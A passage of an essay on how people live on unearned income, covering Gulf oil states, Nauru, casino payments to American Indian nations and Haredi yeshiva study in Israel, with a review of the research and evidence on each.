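Their lives still suggest that people without jobs don't have to live only through relationships. Darwin wanted other naturalists to respect his work, and they could judge it without caring who his family was. In 1853 the Royal Society gave him a medal, partly for his study of barnacles. He had the recognition for skill that Collier values in employment, but he also had unusual ability and servants who cooked and cleaned for him.

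## Gulf citizens supported by oil and migrant labour

The courtiers of Versailles and the rich wives of Cleveland were small minorities in their own countries. In Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), nearly every citizen shares in oil and gas wealth that very few citizens work to produce. Migrants do most of the work. Citizens do have jobs, but governments created many of them largely to share out the money.

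### Jobs, houses and sponsored workers

In Kuwait, the UAE and Qatar, the state owns the oil and gas and usually passes the income on to citizens through government salaries. In June 2026 the public sector employed 80.1% of working Kuwaitis, a share that had barely changed since late 2025, according to Global Payroll Association's *Public-private employment divide persists* (2026). In the UAE the share was about 90% in 2001. Most employed Qataris also work for ministries or state-owned companies.

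Citizens also get free schooling and health care, pay no personal income tax, and pay little or nothing for water and electricity. A newly married Kuwaiti couple can apply for a house or a plot of land with an interest-free building loan, though tens of thousands of families are on the waiting list. Qatar and the UAE have similar schemes. Kuwait also pays a monthly supplement to citizens who work for private firms.

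Migrants held about 85% of jobs in Kuwait in early 2025, according to figures from the Gulf Research Center. Arab Times (2026) reports that they fill 96% of jobs in private firms, and by its figures they also hold a quarter of government jobs. Most workers outside private firms and government are domestic staff, who cook, clean, drive and look after children, and who make up more than a quarter of the workforce. Many citizens therefore have little work they must do at home either. In Qatar and the UAE, migrants make up more than 90% of the workforce.

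A migrant needs a sponsor to enter the country and stay there. The sponsor, usually the employer, takes legal responsibility for the worker, who may have to leave if the job ends. This system, called *kafala*, gives ordinary citizens power over foreigners and sometimes an income. Some citizens have illegally sold work visas, and others have charged foreign businessmen for the use of their names as local partners.

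Recent changes to sponsorship rules have gone in different directions. By 2020 Qatar had allowed most migrants to leave the country or change jobs without their employer's permission, though human rights groups say some employers still punish workers who try. In July 2025 Kuwait began requiring migrants in private firms to get their employer's approval before travelling abroad.

Governments are also trying to move citizens into private-sector jobs. Since 2022 the UAE has required larger private firms to raise the Emirati share of their skilled staff by two percentage points a year or pay a fine, and the state tops up Emirati employees' wages. More than 150,000 Emiratis had private-sector jobs by 2025. In Kuwait, IMF (2026) describes the start of a transition from an "oil dependent welfare state" to a more varied economy, but there is little sign of it yet in the employment figures.

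### Rank in Kuwait and visiting in Bahla

The anthropologist Anh Nga Longva lived in Kuwait and studied how citizens protected their privileges when foreigners greatly outnumbered them. She concluded that sponsorship had become the citizens' most important source of power over migrants. According to a review of her book, *Walls Built on Sand* (1997), she divides the society into six main groups, with Kuwaiti men at the top. The reviewer calls these men the country's "effective nobility". They wear a white robe, the *dishdasha*, which hardly anyone else in the country wears, so a stranger can immediately see who has power.

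A Kuwaiti man can show his rank simply by wearing national dress, without wasting time or money as Veblen's gentleman had to. His citizenship gives him the status that Jahoda thought modern people could reliably get only from employment. But that status depends partly on most of the people around him ranking lower, so Kuwaiti citizenship is a poor model for a society that supports everyone equally.

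Longva also traces the system back to the time before oil, when pearl divers worked under a form of indenture. Many of those divers were locals, whose grandchildren became the employers after oil.

Her account of two sharply separated populations may leave out much of ordinary life. An article in Migration Information Source about a Kuwaiti construction company argues that relations between citizens and migrants there were more complicated than the usual story of exclusion and exploitation. The article acknowledges that the laws are discriminatory, and friendly relations at work don't remove citizens' power to have migrants deported.

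Further south, Limbert's *In the Time of Oil* describes Bahla, an oasis town in the interior of Oman. When Omanis found oil in the 1960s, their country was one of the poorest in the world, with six kilometres of paved road and one hospital. Within about a decade the state was building schools, roads and water pipes.

Women in Bahla spent part of most days visiting neighbours for coffee and dates. Many older women considered these visits a duty and thought less of a neighbour who stayed away. Some younger women, who had studied religion at the new state schools, worried that visiting led to gossip and preferred to read religious texts together. Limbert connects the visits and the argument over them to the new economy rather than to timeless custom. Both groups found company and purpose without a job but disagreed about which use of free time was virtuous.

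When Limbert did her fieldwork in the 1990s, people in Bahla also doubted that their prosperity would last. Oman has much less oil than Kuwait, and residents knew it might run out within a generation. Some spoke of the present as a kind of dream between a poor past and a possibly poor future. Omanis have always had to work more than Kuwaitis or Qataris, so Bahla is better evidence about sudden wealth than about life without work.

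### Satisfaction with light work

National averages suggest that people in the Gulf are fairly satisfied with their lives. In Gallup's figures for 2022 to 2024, which the Oman Observer summarises, the UAE ranked 21st of 147 countries, Kuwait 30th and the United States 24th. But these averages cover all residents, and about nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, so the country's rank is very weak evidence of how satisfied Emiratis are.

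Comparing public-sector and private-sector workers provides better evidence. Research reviewed by Chan and colleagues found that public-sector workers in Arab countries report greater happiness and life satisfaction than private-sector workers. The researchers attribute this to secure jobs, higher pay and lighter workloads, so it is hard to tell which of these makes the workers happier. *Public Sector Work and Happiness*, a study of 124,541 people in the World Values Survey, found that satisfaction with money helps explain why public employees are happier. People who get coveted government jobs may also have had better connections or richer families to begin with. Both groups have jobs, so the comparison cannot show whether Gulf citizens would be as content receiving the salary without working.

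Louise Lambert and colleagues found that unemployment did little harm to the wellbeing of Emirati men, a very different result from the usual one in Europe. Pinto and Graham (2021) compared men of prime working age who were outside the labour force in several regions. These men were the unhappiest, most stressed and angriest group in the United States, but were relatively much more content in the Middle East and North Africa. Pinto and Graham suspect that being out of work carries less stigma where unstable, informal work has long been common. That explanation fits Egypt or Morocco better than Kuwait, where a jobless citizen may have a family that can easily afford to support him.

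Young citizens often wait for a government job. The World Bank cites an estimate that 15.1% of young people in Kuwait's labour force, and nearly 30% of the young women in it, were unemployed in 2025, compared with 2.2% of the whole labour force. The overall rate is misleadingly low because most workers are migrants, who usually have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. According to The Times Kuwait's *Shift in workforce trends as more Kuwaitis turn to private sector employment* (2026), 21,667 citizens registered as looking for work in 2025, and about two-thirds wanted a government post. Applications for private jobs rose by 60% that year, from a low base.

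Like the graduates of Jimma and Meerut, these young people are waiting for jobs that people around them respect. Their chances of getting one are much better, and their families and the state can support them while they wait. They are probably bored or frustrated at times, but there is little sign that waiting keeps them from adult life as completely as it did the young men of Jimma.

Evidence on health is less encouraging. The International Diabetes Federation estimates that about a quarter of adults in Kuwait have diabetes, one of the highest rates in the world. Car travel, extreme heat, rich food and inherited risk all contribute, and light office work probably does too. But desk workers elsewhere have much lower rates, so free time can't be the main cause.

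School results are poor for such rich countries. In an international mathematics test in 2019, Kuwaiti fourth-graders averaged 383 on a scale centred on 500. The children of migrants in Qatar and the UAE typically outscore the children of citizens, although many of these migrants are well-educated professionals who pay for private schools. *A Precarious Balancing Act* (2025) points out that these countries can import the skills they need, and that generous welfare gives citizens less reason to acquire their own. Yet universities have expanded quickly in Qatar and the UAE, so people evidently still want degrees, perhaps because a degree brings rank or a better government post.

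### Teaching Emiratis to be enterprising

The rulers of the UAE have tried to change what citizens want from the state. *Bedouins into Bourgeois* (Jones 2017) describes their campaign to make citizens more patriotic, public-spirited and interested in business. Schools and public festivals taught that a good Emirati would start a company for the sake of the nation instead of expecting the state to provide a job. Jones interviewed officials, including a ruling monarch, and surveyed young people.

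*Innovators…for the Nation?*, a conference paper on the same campaign, describes the main test, which used surveys of 2,001 pupils in 2011 and 2012 at schools that had adopted the new teaching and at ordinary ones. Pupils at the two kinds of school might have differed anyway, so the study also compared younger and older year groups within each kind. If the gap between year groups at the reformed schools differed from the gap at ordinary schools, the teaching was a likely reason.

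Pupils who received the new teaching were more nationalistic, as the rulers intended. But they were also much more likely to think citizens had a right to a government job, and less likely to want to start a business. Jones thinks the praise of the nation made pupils feel entitled to its rewards. That is plausible, since children who keep hearing that Emiratis are exceptional may well conclude that they deserve a good salary.

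The study measured what teenagers said they wanted, not which jobs they later took, and schools were not randomly assigned to the reform. Gulf governments were also raising public salaries in 2011, which may have affected the results. Still, the findings cast doubt on the hope that lessons in initiative can replace a practical reason to use it. It was sensible for an Emirati school-leaver to prefer a secure, well-paid job to a risky business.

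The Saudi anthropologist Madawi Al-Rasheed praises Jones's book but criticises its omissions. Jones found that the campaign increased civic pride and interest in volunteering without leading to demands for democracy. Al-Rasheed replies that the state had detained around a hundred educated Emiratis since 2011 for making such demands. She also notes that Jones says little about migrants, stateless residents or the poorer emirates.

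### Why rulers with oil may not need to bargain

The economist Hazem Beblawi and the political scientist Giacomo Luciani set out the best-known theory of such countries in *The Rentier State* (1987). A rentier state lives on income from a resource instead of taxes on its people's work, and distributes part of that income to citizens. In Beblawi's version, the money comes from abroad, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help produce it.

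Luciani compared states that live off taxes with states that hand money out. A government that needs taxes has to care whether people produce anything, and to persuade or force them to pay. Taxpayers can hide their income, refuse to cooperate or demand a say in how the government spends their money. A government with oil can do without taxes, so it has little reason to offer representation. Citizens who want more can usually get it faster by seeking favour with officials than by organising to change the rules, much as the nobles at Versailles competed for the king's attention.

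Beblawi also thought such states produce a "rentier mentality", in which people come to see income as the result of luck or position instead of work and risk. The Emirati pupils who believed they had a right to a government job fit this description, though they were also right about how their parents got paid.

Because citizens pay few taxes and migrants do most of the work, the theory predicts that citizens will lose bargaining power, the same loss that pessimists about automation fear. But rulers may still need other things from citizens.

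### Tests of the theory

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the American political scientist Michael Ross, was the first large statistical test of that question. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, Ross found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. He found some support for three explanations: oil-rich governments tax little and spend heavily, they can afford strong security forces, and their countries get rich without the shift into industrial and service jobs that often helps people organise.

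Michael Herb objected in 2005 that this kind of comparison treats Kuwait as if it should resemble other rich countries. Without oil it would probably have been poor, and poor countries are often undemocratic too. When he estimated how rich each country would have been without its oil, most of oil's apparent harm to democracy disappeared. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew.

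Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered that foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. They found that oil did make dictatorships last longer after the takeovers. This is a good reply because the theory is about governments that receive oil money, not countries that merely have oil. On balance, the evidence suggests that oil helps existing autocracies survive, but gives much less reason to think it turns democracies into autocracies.

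Norway was already a democracy with an effective civil service when it found oil in 1969. It puts its oil revenue into a national fund, limits how much the government may spend from it each year, and still taxes its citizens heavily. Most Norwegian adults have ordinary jobs. Norway therefore fits Luciani's point about taxes better than critics of that point sometimes suggest. It is also one reason to doubt that income from AI would produce the same politics everywhere.

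Kuwait fits the theory less well. Its citizens paid no income tax but for decades elected a parliament that could question and remove ministers. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), Herb traces this to a foreign threat. When Kuwait became independent in 1961, Iraq claimed it, and the emir needed to show that the people supported him. Kuwaiti rulers suspended parliament in 1976 and again in 1986. The second suspension ended in 1992, after Iraq had occupied the country and the exiled ruling family had again needed its citizens' loyalty.

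Herb shows that Kuwaitis gain little when private firms grow, because few citizens work for these firms and the state hardly taxes them. Kuwaitis' representatives in parliament used their power to defend government jobs and benefits, and often to block projects that would mainly have enriched businessmen. Emiratis had no parliament with this power, and their rulers built cities for investors and foreign workers, where citizens became a very small minority. Voting helped Kuwaitis protect their share of the oil wealth, but it probably also made their economy more dependent on oil.

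Giving citizens more money did not always prevent unrest in the Gulf in 2011. As protests spread across the Arab world, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and free staple food for more than a year. Qatar raised civil servants' salaries by 60%. Qatar stayed calm, but in Kuwait protesters angry about corruption stormed the parliament building that November, and the prime minister resigned.

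The UAE both spent money and arrested people. Forstenlechner, Rutledge and Alnuaimi describe the detention of Muslim Brotherhood activists in 2012. Critics accused the authorities of exaggerating the threat to delay political reform and discourage further petitions, although leaked American cables suggest that officials' fears were genuine and long-standing. Chan and colleagues write that after oil prices fell in 2014, Gulf governments cut subsidies and often met complaints with more repression.

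The political scientist Nimah Mazaheri gives more weight to gratitude, arguing in Tufts Now's *A political scientist examines the region for clues about past political patterns* (2023) that lavish support has made many citizens of oil states content with the status quo and sceptical of democracy. This is surely true of some, but people who live under a government that jails its critics may not tell an interviewer what they think, so surveys can't easily distinguish satisfaction from caution.

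In May 2024 Kuwait's emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved parliament again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the country's highest court sentenced five former members of parliament to between one and three years in prison. Their offences included challenging the emir's powers, insulting judges and spreading false news. The court also overturned the acquittals of 15 other people, most of them former members, and convicted them without imposing a sentence.

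Kuwait has also been revoking people's citizenship. Euronews' *الكويت تشدد قانون الجنسية* (2026) reports that the campaign has affected thousands of people. In August 2026 the government approved changes to the citizenship law that remove naturalised citizens' political rights and widen the grounds for revocation, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026). Unlike the unemployed workers of Marienthal, who could remain Austrian citizens, people who lose Kuwaiti citizenship can also lose their government jobs, housing loans and right to sponsor workers.

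Kuwait's recent history supports a modified form of the theory. Its citizens had no taxes or labour to withhold, but they still won real power, mostly when the rulers feared Iraq and needed their loyalty. Since that need faded, citizens have been unable to keep that power secure.

### When the income stops

Gulf citizens also depend on events they can't control. The World Bank expected the regional war to shrink Kuwait's economy by 6.4% in 2026, assuming it restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for three months. Kuwait can draw on one of the world's largest investment funds, so its experience doesn't show what its citizens would do without one.

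Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, became independent in 1968 and soon took control of its phosphate, which farmers abroad used as fertiliser. In the 1970s its income per person was among the highest in the world. Nauruans paid no income tax and got free health care and schooling, while migrants from other Pacific islands and China did most of the mining.

The government put part of the revenue into a trust for the time when the phosphate ran out, and at its peak the trust held more than A$1 billion. Successive governments borrowed against it, lost money on hotels and an airline, and backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. By the early 2000s, the easily mined phosphate had nearly run out and most of the money was gone. The government couldn't reliably pay its staff, and in 2004 creditors took over its office tower in Melbourne.

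Mining had also stripped most of the island's interior, so people could not go back to living off the land. From 2001 Nauru earned much of its income by holding asylum seekers for Australia, which gave Australian governments great influence over the island. Nauru introduced an income tax in 2014. Diabetes was already common during the boom, when a mid-1970s survey found it in about a third of adults.

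Nauru is another exception to rentier state theory, because Nauruans had elected their parliament throughout and often changed their government. Elections did not save the trust, perhaps because voters who paid no tax had little reason to check the accounts until the payments stopped.

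## Casino payments to members of American Indian nations

Like Nauruans, members of some American Indian nations get money from a business that their own elected government controls. The 1988 federal law governing casinos on Indian land requires nations to spend their casino profits on government, members' welfare, economic development, local agencies or charity, according to *Casino Ownership and Health-Related Community Resources Among Native American Tribes in California*. Nations may also pay some of the profits directly to members if the federal government approves the plan, though many nations with casinos make no such payments.

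The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in western North Carolina, divides half of its casino profits equally among its members. Researchers had already been interviewing local children for several years when the casino opened in the mid-1990s, so they could compare the same children before and after the payments began. Nobody could do this at Marienthal or on the Australian settlements.

### The size of the payments

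The Eastern Band pays its members twice a year. The first payment was $575, and in December 2006 about 13,500 members each received $4,699, according to *Eastern Cherokee per capita payouts up 12 percent* (2006). The two payments in 2012 totaled slightly over $7,000, according to *Eastern Cherokee gaming per capita payment was about $7K* (2012), so the average payment that year was lower than the one in December 2006.

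Adults get the money whether or not they work, marry or live on the reservation. A fund holds each child's share until adulthood. *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) estimates that in the first few years the payments raised the average Cherokee family's income by about $3,500 a year, or 15.4%. That much helps a poor family, but it is too little for anyone to give up a job.

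### A study that began before the money

The Great Smoky Mountains Study started in 1993 with 1,420 children aged 9, 11 and 13, about 350 of them American Indian. Interviewers questioned the children and their parents every year until the children were 16, and later questioned only the children, once they were adults. Researchers designed the study to measure mental illness, not to test the effects of cash.

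Cherokee families received payments and their neighbours did not, but the two groups already differed. Cherokee families had about $13,000 a year less, for example. Akee and colleagues therefore also compared children of different ages. By 16, Cherokee children in the youngest group had lived with the payments for about four years and those in the middle group for about two. The oldest were already past 16 when the payments began. The researchers measured how the younger Cherokee children differed from the older ones at the same ages, then subtracted the corresponding difference among the neighbours' children. This removes the effect of anything that changed for all local children, such as a stronger economy.

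The comparison doesn't account for other changes that affected only Cherokee children. Akee and colleagues looked for such changes and found that federal funding had not risen, and that the Eastern Band's new health and school programmes mostly came after the youngest children turned 16. The casino also created jobs, but the parents in the study were no more likely to be working than before.

### Effects on children and parents

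*Relationships between poverty and psychopathology* (Costello, Compton and colleagues, 2003) reported the first results. The payments lifted 14% of families out of poverty, while 53% stayed poor and 32% had never been poor. Before the casino opened, children in families that later left poverty had an average of 4.28 psychiatric symptoms, compared with 2.75 for children who had never been poor. After it opened, the average for children whose families left poverty fell to about the level of the never-poor children, while children who remained poor did not improve.

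Costello's group found that behavioural symptoms such as fighting, stealing and defying adults fell, but anxiety and depression did not change. When Akee and colleagues analysed the same study 15 years later, however, they found that emotional symptoms had fallen by 37% of a standard deviation and behavioural symptoms by 23%. Costello's group compared families that left poverty with those that didn't, while Akee's compared all the Cherokee children with their neighbours. Akee's estimates for emotional symptoms also ranged from 7% to 57% of a standard deviation, depending on the comparison, so the improvement in behaviour is the more reliable finding.

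The personality results are harder to interpret, because neuroticism rose while emotional symptoms fell. Cherokee children became more conscientious and agreeable, by roughly a fifth to two-fifths of a standard deviation, but they also scored higher on neuroticism. The researchers measured neuroticism by asking parents whether a child felt unloved, inferior or helpless, whereas the fall in emotional symptoms came mostly from the children's own reports. Parents who had less to worry about may have noticed more of their children's unhappiness, but the study can't show this.

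*The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income* (Gibson, Hearty and Craig, 2020) summarises an earlier paper by Akee's group, from 2010, on schooling and crime. Cherokee children whose families had been poor completed 1.1 more years of education by age 21 and were more likely to finish high school by 19. Children from better-off Cherokee families stayed in school no longer than before. At 16 and 17, Cherokee teenagers were 22% less likely to have been arrested, and their parents were arrested less often.

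The extra schooling may not be entirely due to the parents' income. Members who had graduated from high school could collect their own payments at 18, while others had to wait until 21, which gave teenagers a good reason to graduate. However, better-off Cherokee teenagers had the same reason, and their schooling did not change.

Parents did not work less, and they were no more or less likely to be married. They did supervise their children slightly better, argue with them less and get on better with each other. Akee and colleagues think less worry about money made family life calmer. Their evidence fits this explanation, though they had no record of how families spent the money.

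Swedish lottery prizes did not have similar effects on children, according to research that Akee and colleagues cite. They point out that a prize comes only once, and that Swedish children already have good schools and health care whatever their parents earn. If the second difference matters more, the Cherokee results show the benefits of relieving poverty and are a poor guide to how extra money would help people who already have enough.

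### The children as adults

Researchers have continued to interview the same people, and have found different benefits at different ages:

| Age | Better among Cherokee participants | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | Behavioural symptoms, arrests | Anxiety and depression (2003 analysis) |
| 21 | Alcohol and cannabis problems | Other psychiatric disorders |
| 25 to 30 | Anxiety, depression, cannabis symptoms, health, finances, risky or illegal behaviour | Alcohol symptoms, social relationships |
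| Late 30s, parents only | None found | Ten measures of home life |

Copeland, Tong and colleagues (2022) report the results for ages 25 to 30 in *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning*. After adjusting for differences in childhood, they found that Cherokee participants had about a third as many anxiety symptoms as their neighbours and half as many depression symptoms. They argue that people's problems change as they grow up, and that the money helped with whichever problem was most pressing at each age. That is possible, but some differences will also appear by chance when a study measures many outcomes at many ages.

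Copeland and colleagues' best evidence is that people whose families had received more money did better. Those who had lived with the payments for six years before turning 18 had fewer symptoms than those who had lived with them for two, and those with two American Indian parents had fewer than those with one. Every Cherokee participant also received payments as an adult, so adult income can't easily explain this pattern. But children with two American Indian parents at home may have done better partly because having two parents at home helps, regardless of money.

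The next generation's results are mixed. Bruckner, Bustos and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes*, studied third-graders in three counties. They estimate that ten more years of payments during a Cherokee mother's childhood raised her child's test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly half a year of learning. However, the Cherokee children's scores did not rise. Their neighbours' scores fell steeply and theirs did not, so the estimate depends on assuming that the Cherokee children's scores would have fallen just as far without the payments.

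*Family cash transfers in childhood and birthing persons and birth outcomes* (Bustos, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that women who had lived with the payments for longer as children had their own children slightly later and weighed less before pregnancy, but were just as likely to smoke while pregnant. *Intergenerational Effects of a Family Cash Transfer on the Home Environment* (2023) compared 739 participants who had become parents, and found that Cherokee homes were no better or worse than others on any of ten measures, including food shortages, drug use and family chaos. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. Most homes in both groups were doing fairly well, so there may have been little to improve.

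### Accidents after payday

The payments also did serious harm. Gibson and colleagues report that the risk of accidental death among the Eastern Cherokee was 2.6 times as high in months when payments arrived as in other months. Half of the deaths involved motor vehicles. People told researchers that some members spent the money, especially the first large cheque, on cars, drink and drugs. That cheque paid out everything that had built up during childhood.

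Alaska has a similar problem. The state pays every resident a share of its oil revenue once a year, and deaths among urban Alaskans rose by 13% in the weeks after the payment. Large, infrequent payments may therefore do more harm than the same money paid weekly, but the Eastern Band hasn't tested weekly payments. The Cherokee payments also made young adults from families that had been poor more likely to be obese, though they made those from richer families less likely to be.

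These deaths resemble what happened on army paydays at Tsumkwe. Large cash payments can be dangerous, even if they improve most recipients' lives.

### How the Florida Seminole used their money

For *High Stakes* (2008), the anthropologist Jessica Cattelino studied what a whole nation can do with casino money, a question that surveys of Cherokee children do little to answer. She worked among the Seminole of Florida, who in 1979 opened a high-stakes bingo hall near Fort Lauderdale, the first run by an American Indian nation. The county sheriff tried to close it, but the federal courts ruled for the Seminole, and other nations soon opened halls of their own.

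Seminole families used to live in camps of *chickees*, open-sided houses with thatched roofs, grouped around women of the same clan. Federal housing programmes moved many of them into rows of concrete houses designed for a couple and their children. Casino money allowed the Seminole government to run its own housing programme, and families had more say over what their houses looked like and which relatives lived nearby. The money also paid for clinics, care for old people, a school, language teaching and a museum. Members received regular dividends, and some worried that these would make young people lazy.

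Cattelino mainly argues that the Seminole used casino money for things they already valued and to take over work that federal officials had once done for them. She calls this an exercise of sovereignty, meaning a nation's right to govern itself. She found that casino wealth paid for much of the teaching and ceremony that kept Seminole culture going, though many outsiders had expected it to destroy that culture. The people of Edward River had done something similar when they fitted European goods into their own myths.

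Wealth also gave outsiders a new argument against American Indian nations. Many Americans think of Indians as poor, and conclude that rich ones aren't really Indian or no longer need special rights. In 1993 Donald Trump, who then owned competing casinos, told Congress that members of a casino-owning nation in Connecticut "don't look like Indians to me". Cattelino calls this a double bind in a later article, because a nation needs money to govern itself, but once it has money, other people question its right to govern itself.

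Cattelino lived among the Seminole and observed how they used their new power, but she had no comparison group and did not measure life satisfaction. Her work is much better evidence about self-government than about whether individual Seminoles were happier.

*Impacts of casinos on key pathways to health* reports a similar mixture of good and bad effects from interviews in California. According to Gibson and colleagues' summary, people worried less about money and could more easily afford healthy food and exercise, but elders complained of more gambling, drug use and bad eating. People also said that some of the young had stopped working, though official records showed no overall change in work.

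### Owned income and welfare

Casino payments differ from welfare partly because earning money doesn't reduce them. A Cherokee member who takes a second job keeps the full payment, whereas a man in Marienthal lost his relief for playing a mouth organ. Every member gets the same amount, so receiving it doesn't mark anyone as a failure. The money also belongs to the nation, and members choose the government that distributes it.

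The Eastern Band's government can add new sources of income. McKie B.P. (2026), in *Growing and growing*, reports that its council approved payments from the tribe's legal cannabis business in March 2026. The Eastern Band's chief auditor, Blankenship (2026), reported in July 2026 that the June distribution had no significant problems. Aboriginal communities had no such control over the Australian programmes, which distant ministers could redesign or abolish.

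Cattelino makes a good case that ownership matters politically. There is less evidence that ownership makes the money better for people's health. Costello and colleagues found that non-Indian children whose families left poverty during the same years improved in much the same way, though their families owned no casino. These children's parents may have differed from other poor parents in ways that helped the children, but the simplest explanation is that more money helped both groups.

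Either way, the Cherokee results count against the strongest version of Noel Pearson's claim that unearned income is harmful in itself. The Eastern Band, a poor community that had suffered conquest, gave its members money with almost no conditions, and their children did better. Pearson could fairly reply that the parents still had jobs. Other American programmes have had less impressive results. Jaffee, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Annual Research Review*, conclude that cash usually improves young people's mental health only slightly, and that much of the American evidence comes from a few studies, including the Cherokee one.

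Owning a casino also gives a nation only limited control over the income. Congress sets the rules for Indian casinos, and most large ones need an agreement with the surrounding state. The casinos depend on customers from outside the nation, who could stop coming.

### Nations that pay enough to live on

A few small nations with casinos near big cities pay far more than the Eastern Band. The Shakopee Mdewakanton Sioux Community, near Minneapolis, has only a few hundred members. In 2012 the New York Times, citing court records, reported that each adult received about $84,000 a month. The community's chairman told the newspaper that 99.2% of members were unemployed, and that this was entirely voluntary.

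This is close to what a very productive automated economy might create, but hardly anyone has studied it. The community guards its privacy, and no published survey compares its members' health or satisfaction with those of similar people who have jobs. The chairman's figure does suggest that most people will stop working if they are paid enough and their neighbours stop too, whereas most Swedish and American lottery winners kept working.

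Gibson and colleagues cite a study of all American Indian nations between 1990 and 2000 that found less dramatic changes. It linked casinos to lower unemployment, but also to a fall of about 7% in the share of American Indians working or looking for work. Casinos provide jobs as well as payments, so the study can't show how many people stopped working because of the payments.

Large equal shares also give members a reason to keep their numbers small. Between 2004 and 2006, when each adult member received well over $100,000 a year, the Pechanga Band of southern California removed more than 200 adults from its rolls. The expelled members lost their votes as well as their payments. The band's officials said they did not meet its ancestry rules, while many of the expelled said the remaining members wanted bigger shares. American courts generally leave such decisions to the nations, so the expelled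 members had almost nowhere to appeal.

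## Ultra-Orthodox men in Israel who study instead of working

The Israeli government has surveyed ultra-Orthodox Jews about their lives for years, whereas nobody has surveyed how satisfied the Shakopee Mdewakanton are without jobs. The ultra-Orthodox, or Haredim, follow strict religious rules and avoid much of modern culture. Many Haredi men study religious texts full time well into adulthood, while their families live on the wives' wages, state payments and charity.

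Among Haredi men aged 25 to 66, 54% have jobs, compared with more than 80% of other Jewish men in Israel, according to the *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025). The rate for Haredi women is 81%, about the same as for other Jewish women. The report puts the Haredi population at about 1.45 million, or 14.3% of Israelis. The Haredi Institute for Public Affairs counted 1.26 million, or 12.5%, at the end of 2024, according to Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*.

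Unmarried men study at a religious college called a yeshiva, and married men study at a kollel, which usually pays them a small stipend. Yeshivas and kollels had about 169,000 students in 2023, 83% more than ten years earlier.

| Share (%) | Haredim | Other Jews in Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Families in poverty, 2023 | 33 | 14 |
| Households short of adequate food, 2024 | 25 | 19 |
| People who volunteer | 40 | 23 |
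| People who give money to their community | 89 | 61 |
| People who could meet an unexpected expense without family help | 41 | 63 |

Haredi families are more than twice as likely as other Jewish families to be poor, but only somewhat more likely to lack food. They spend carefully, shop at cheap community outlets and borrow from interest-free loan funds that other Haredim run.

### Life in the study hall

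Israeli yeshivas follow a routine similar to the one the sociologist William Helmreich described at American yeshivas in *The World of the Yeshiva* (1982). Students pray early and study in morning, afternoon and evening sessions. The year has three terms, with breaks around the main holidays. Some men study up to 12 hours a day, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *In a Post-Work World, Israel’s Ultra-Orthodox Point the Way*.

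They spend most of this time on the Talmud, a huge collection of rabbinic debates about law. Students prepare a passage in pairs, reading it aloud and arguing about what it means in a hall full of other pairs, and then hear a teacher lecture on it. A man who arrives late wastes his partner's morning as well as his own, so he has a reason to be punctual that the unemployed men of Marienthal had lost.

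Study also gives men status. The most famous yeshivas choose their students, and everyone in the study hall knows who asks the sharpest questions. Matchmakers ask where and how well a young man studies, and a brilliant student can hope to marry into a family that will help buy the couple an apartment. Haredi men marry at about 23 on average, and one who has left his studies for a job may find it harder to make a good match. In the Ethiopian city of Jimma, by contrast, young men without respectable jobs could not marry.

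Haredim regard study as a religious duty, and many believe it protects the Jewish people as much as the army does. A student therefore has a purpose that his whole community honours, along with the other latent benefits on Jahoda's list.

The anthropologist Nurit Stadler interviewed students for *Yeshiva Fundamentalism* (2009), meeting them outside the study halls because only men could join. Many were frustrated with the ideal of a man who withdraws from the world to study. Some admired soldiers, and others wanted to earn a living or spend more time with their children. Students also compete to excel at scholarship, and most will never be outstanding Talmudists.

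### Why the men study for so long

Haredi men in Israel studied full time until they were 40 on average, according to *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* (Berman, 2000). The economist Eli Berman asked why the fathers of poor families would choose study over work. The obvious explanation was the military draft, because a man could defer his service only while he studied full time and did no paid work. He became permanently exempt at 41, or at 35 if he had five children.

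But many men went on studying after the army could no longer call them up. *Subsidized Sacrifice*, a companion paper (Berman, 1999), found that 46% of Haredi men aged 41 to 45 were still in yeshiva. Berman estimated that a 35-year-old student could earn more than twice his stipend by working. Love of learning did not seem to explain the choice either, because followers of the same rabbis in richer communities abroad rarely studied past 25. In Montreal's Hasidic community, 6% of men aged 25 or over studied full time, compared with 60% of Haredi men aged 25 to 54 in Israel.

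Berman's own explanation is that long study shows commitment to a community whose members help each other a great deal. Haredim lend each other money and goods without interest, visit the sick and find spouses for each other's children. This help may attract people who would give little back, so members need a way to recognise who is committed. Years of study are good evidence because a man gives up much more by studying if he could earn high wages or cares a lot about money. A few years may be enough in New York, but in Israel a 30-year-old student may only be avoiding the army, so to show his commitment he has to keep studying after the exemption has stopped benefiting him.

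If this is right, the state largely wastes the money it spends on students. A bigger stipend makes membership more attractive to uncommitted people, and committed men then have to study longer to distinguish themselves. Berman thought the draft exemption had the same effect.

His best evidence about subsidies comes from Shas, a party founded in the 1980s by Sephardi Haredim, whose families came from the Middle East and North Africa. Shas won large sums for its own schools and yeshivas. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, full-time study among Sephardi Haredi men of working age rose from 38% to 53.9%. Among Ashkenazi Haredim, whose families came from Europe, it rose only from 46.8% to 54.4%. This is good evidence that money lengthens study, but because stipends make study easier to afford, the figures would look much the same even if nobody were studying to prove anything.

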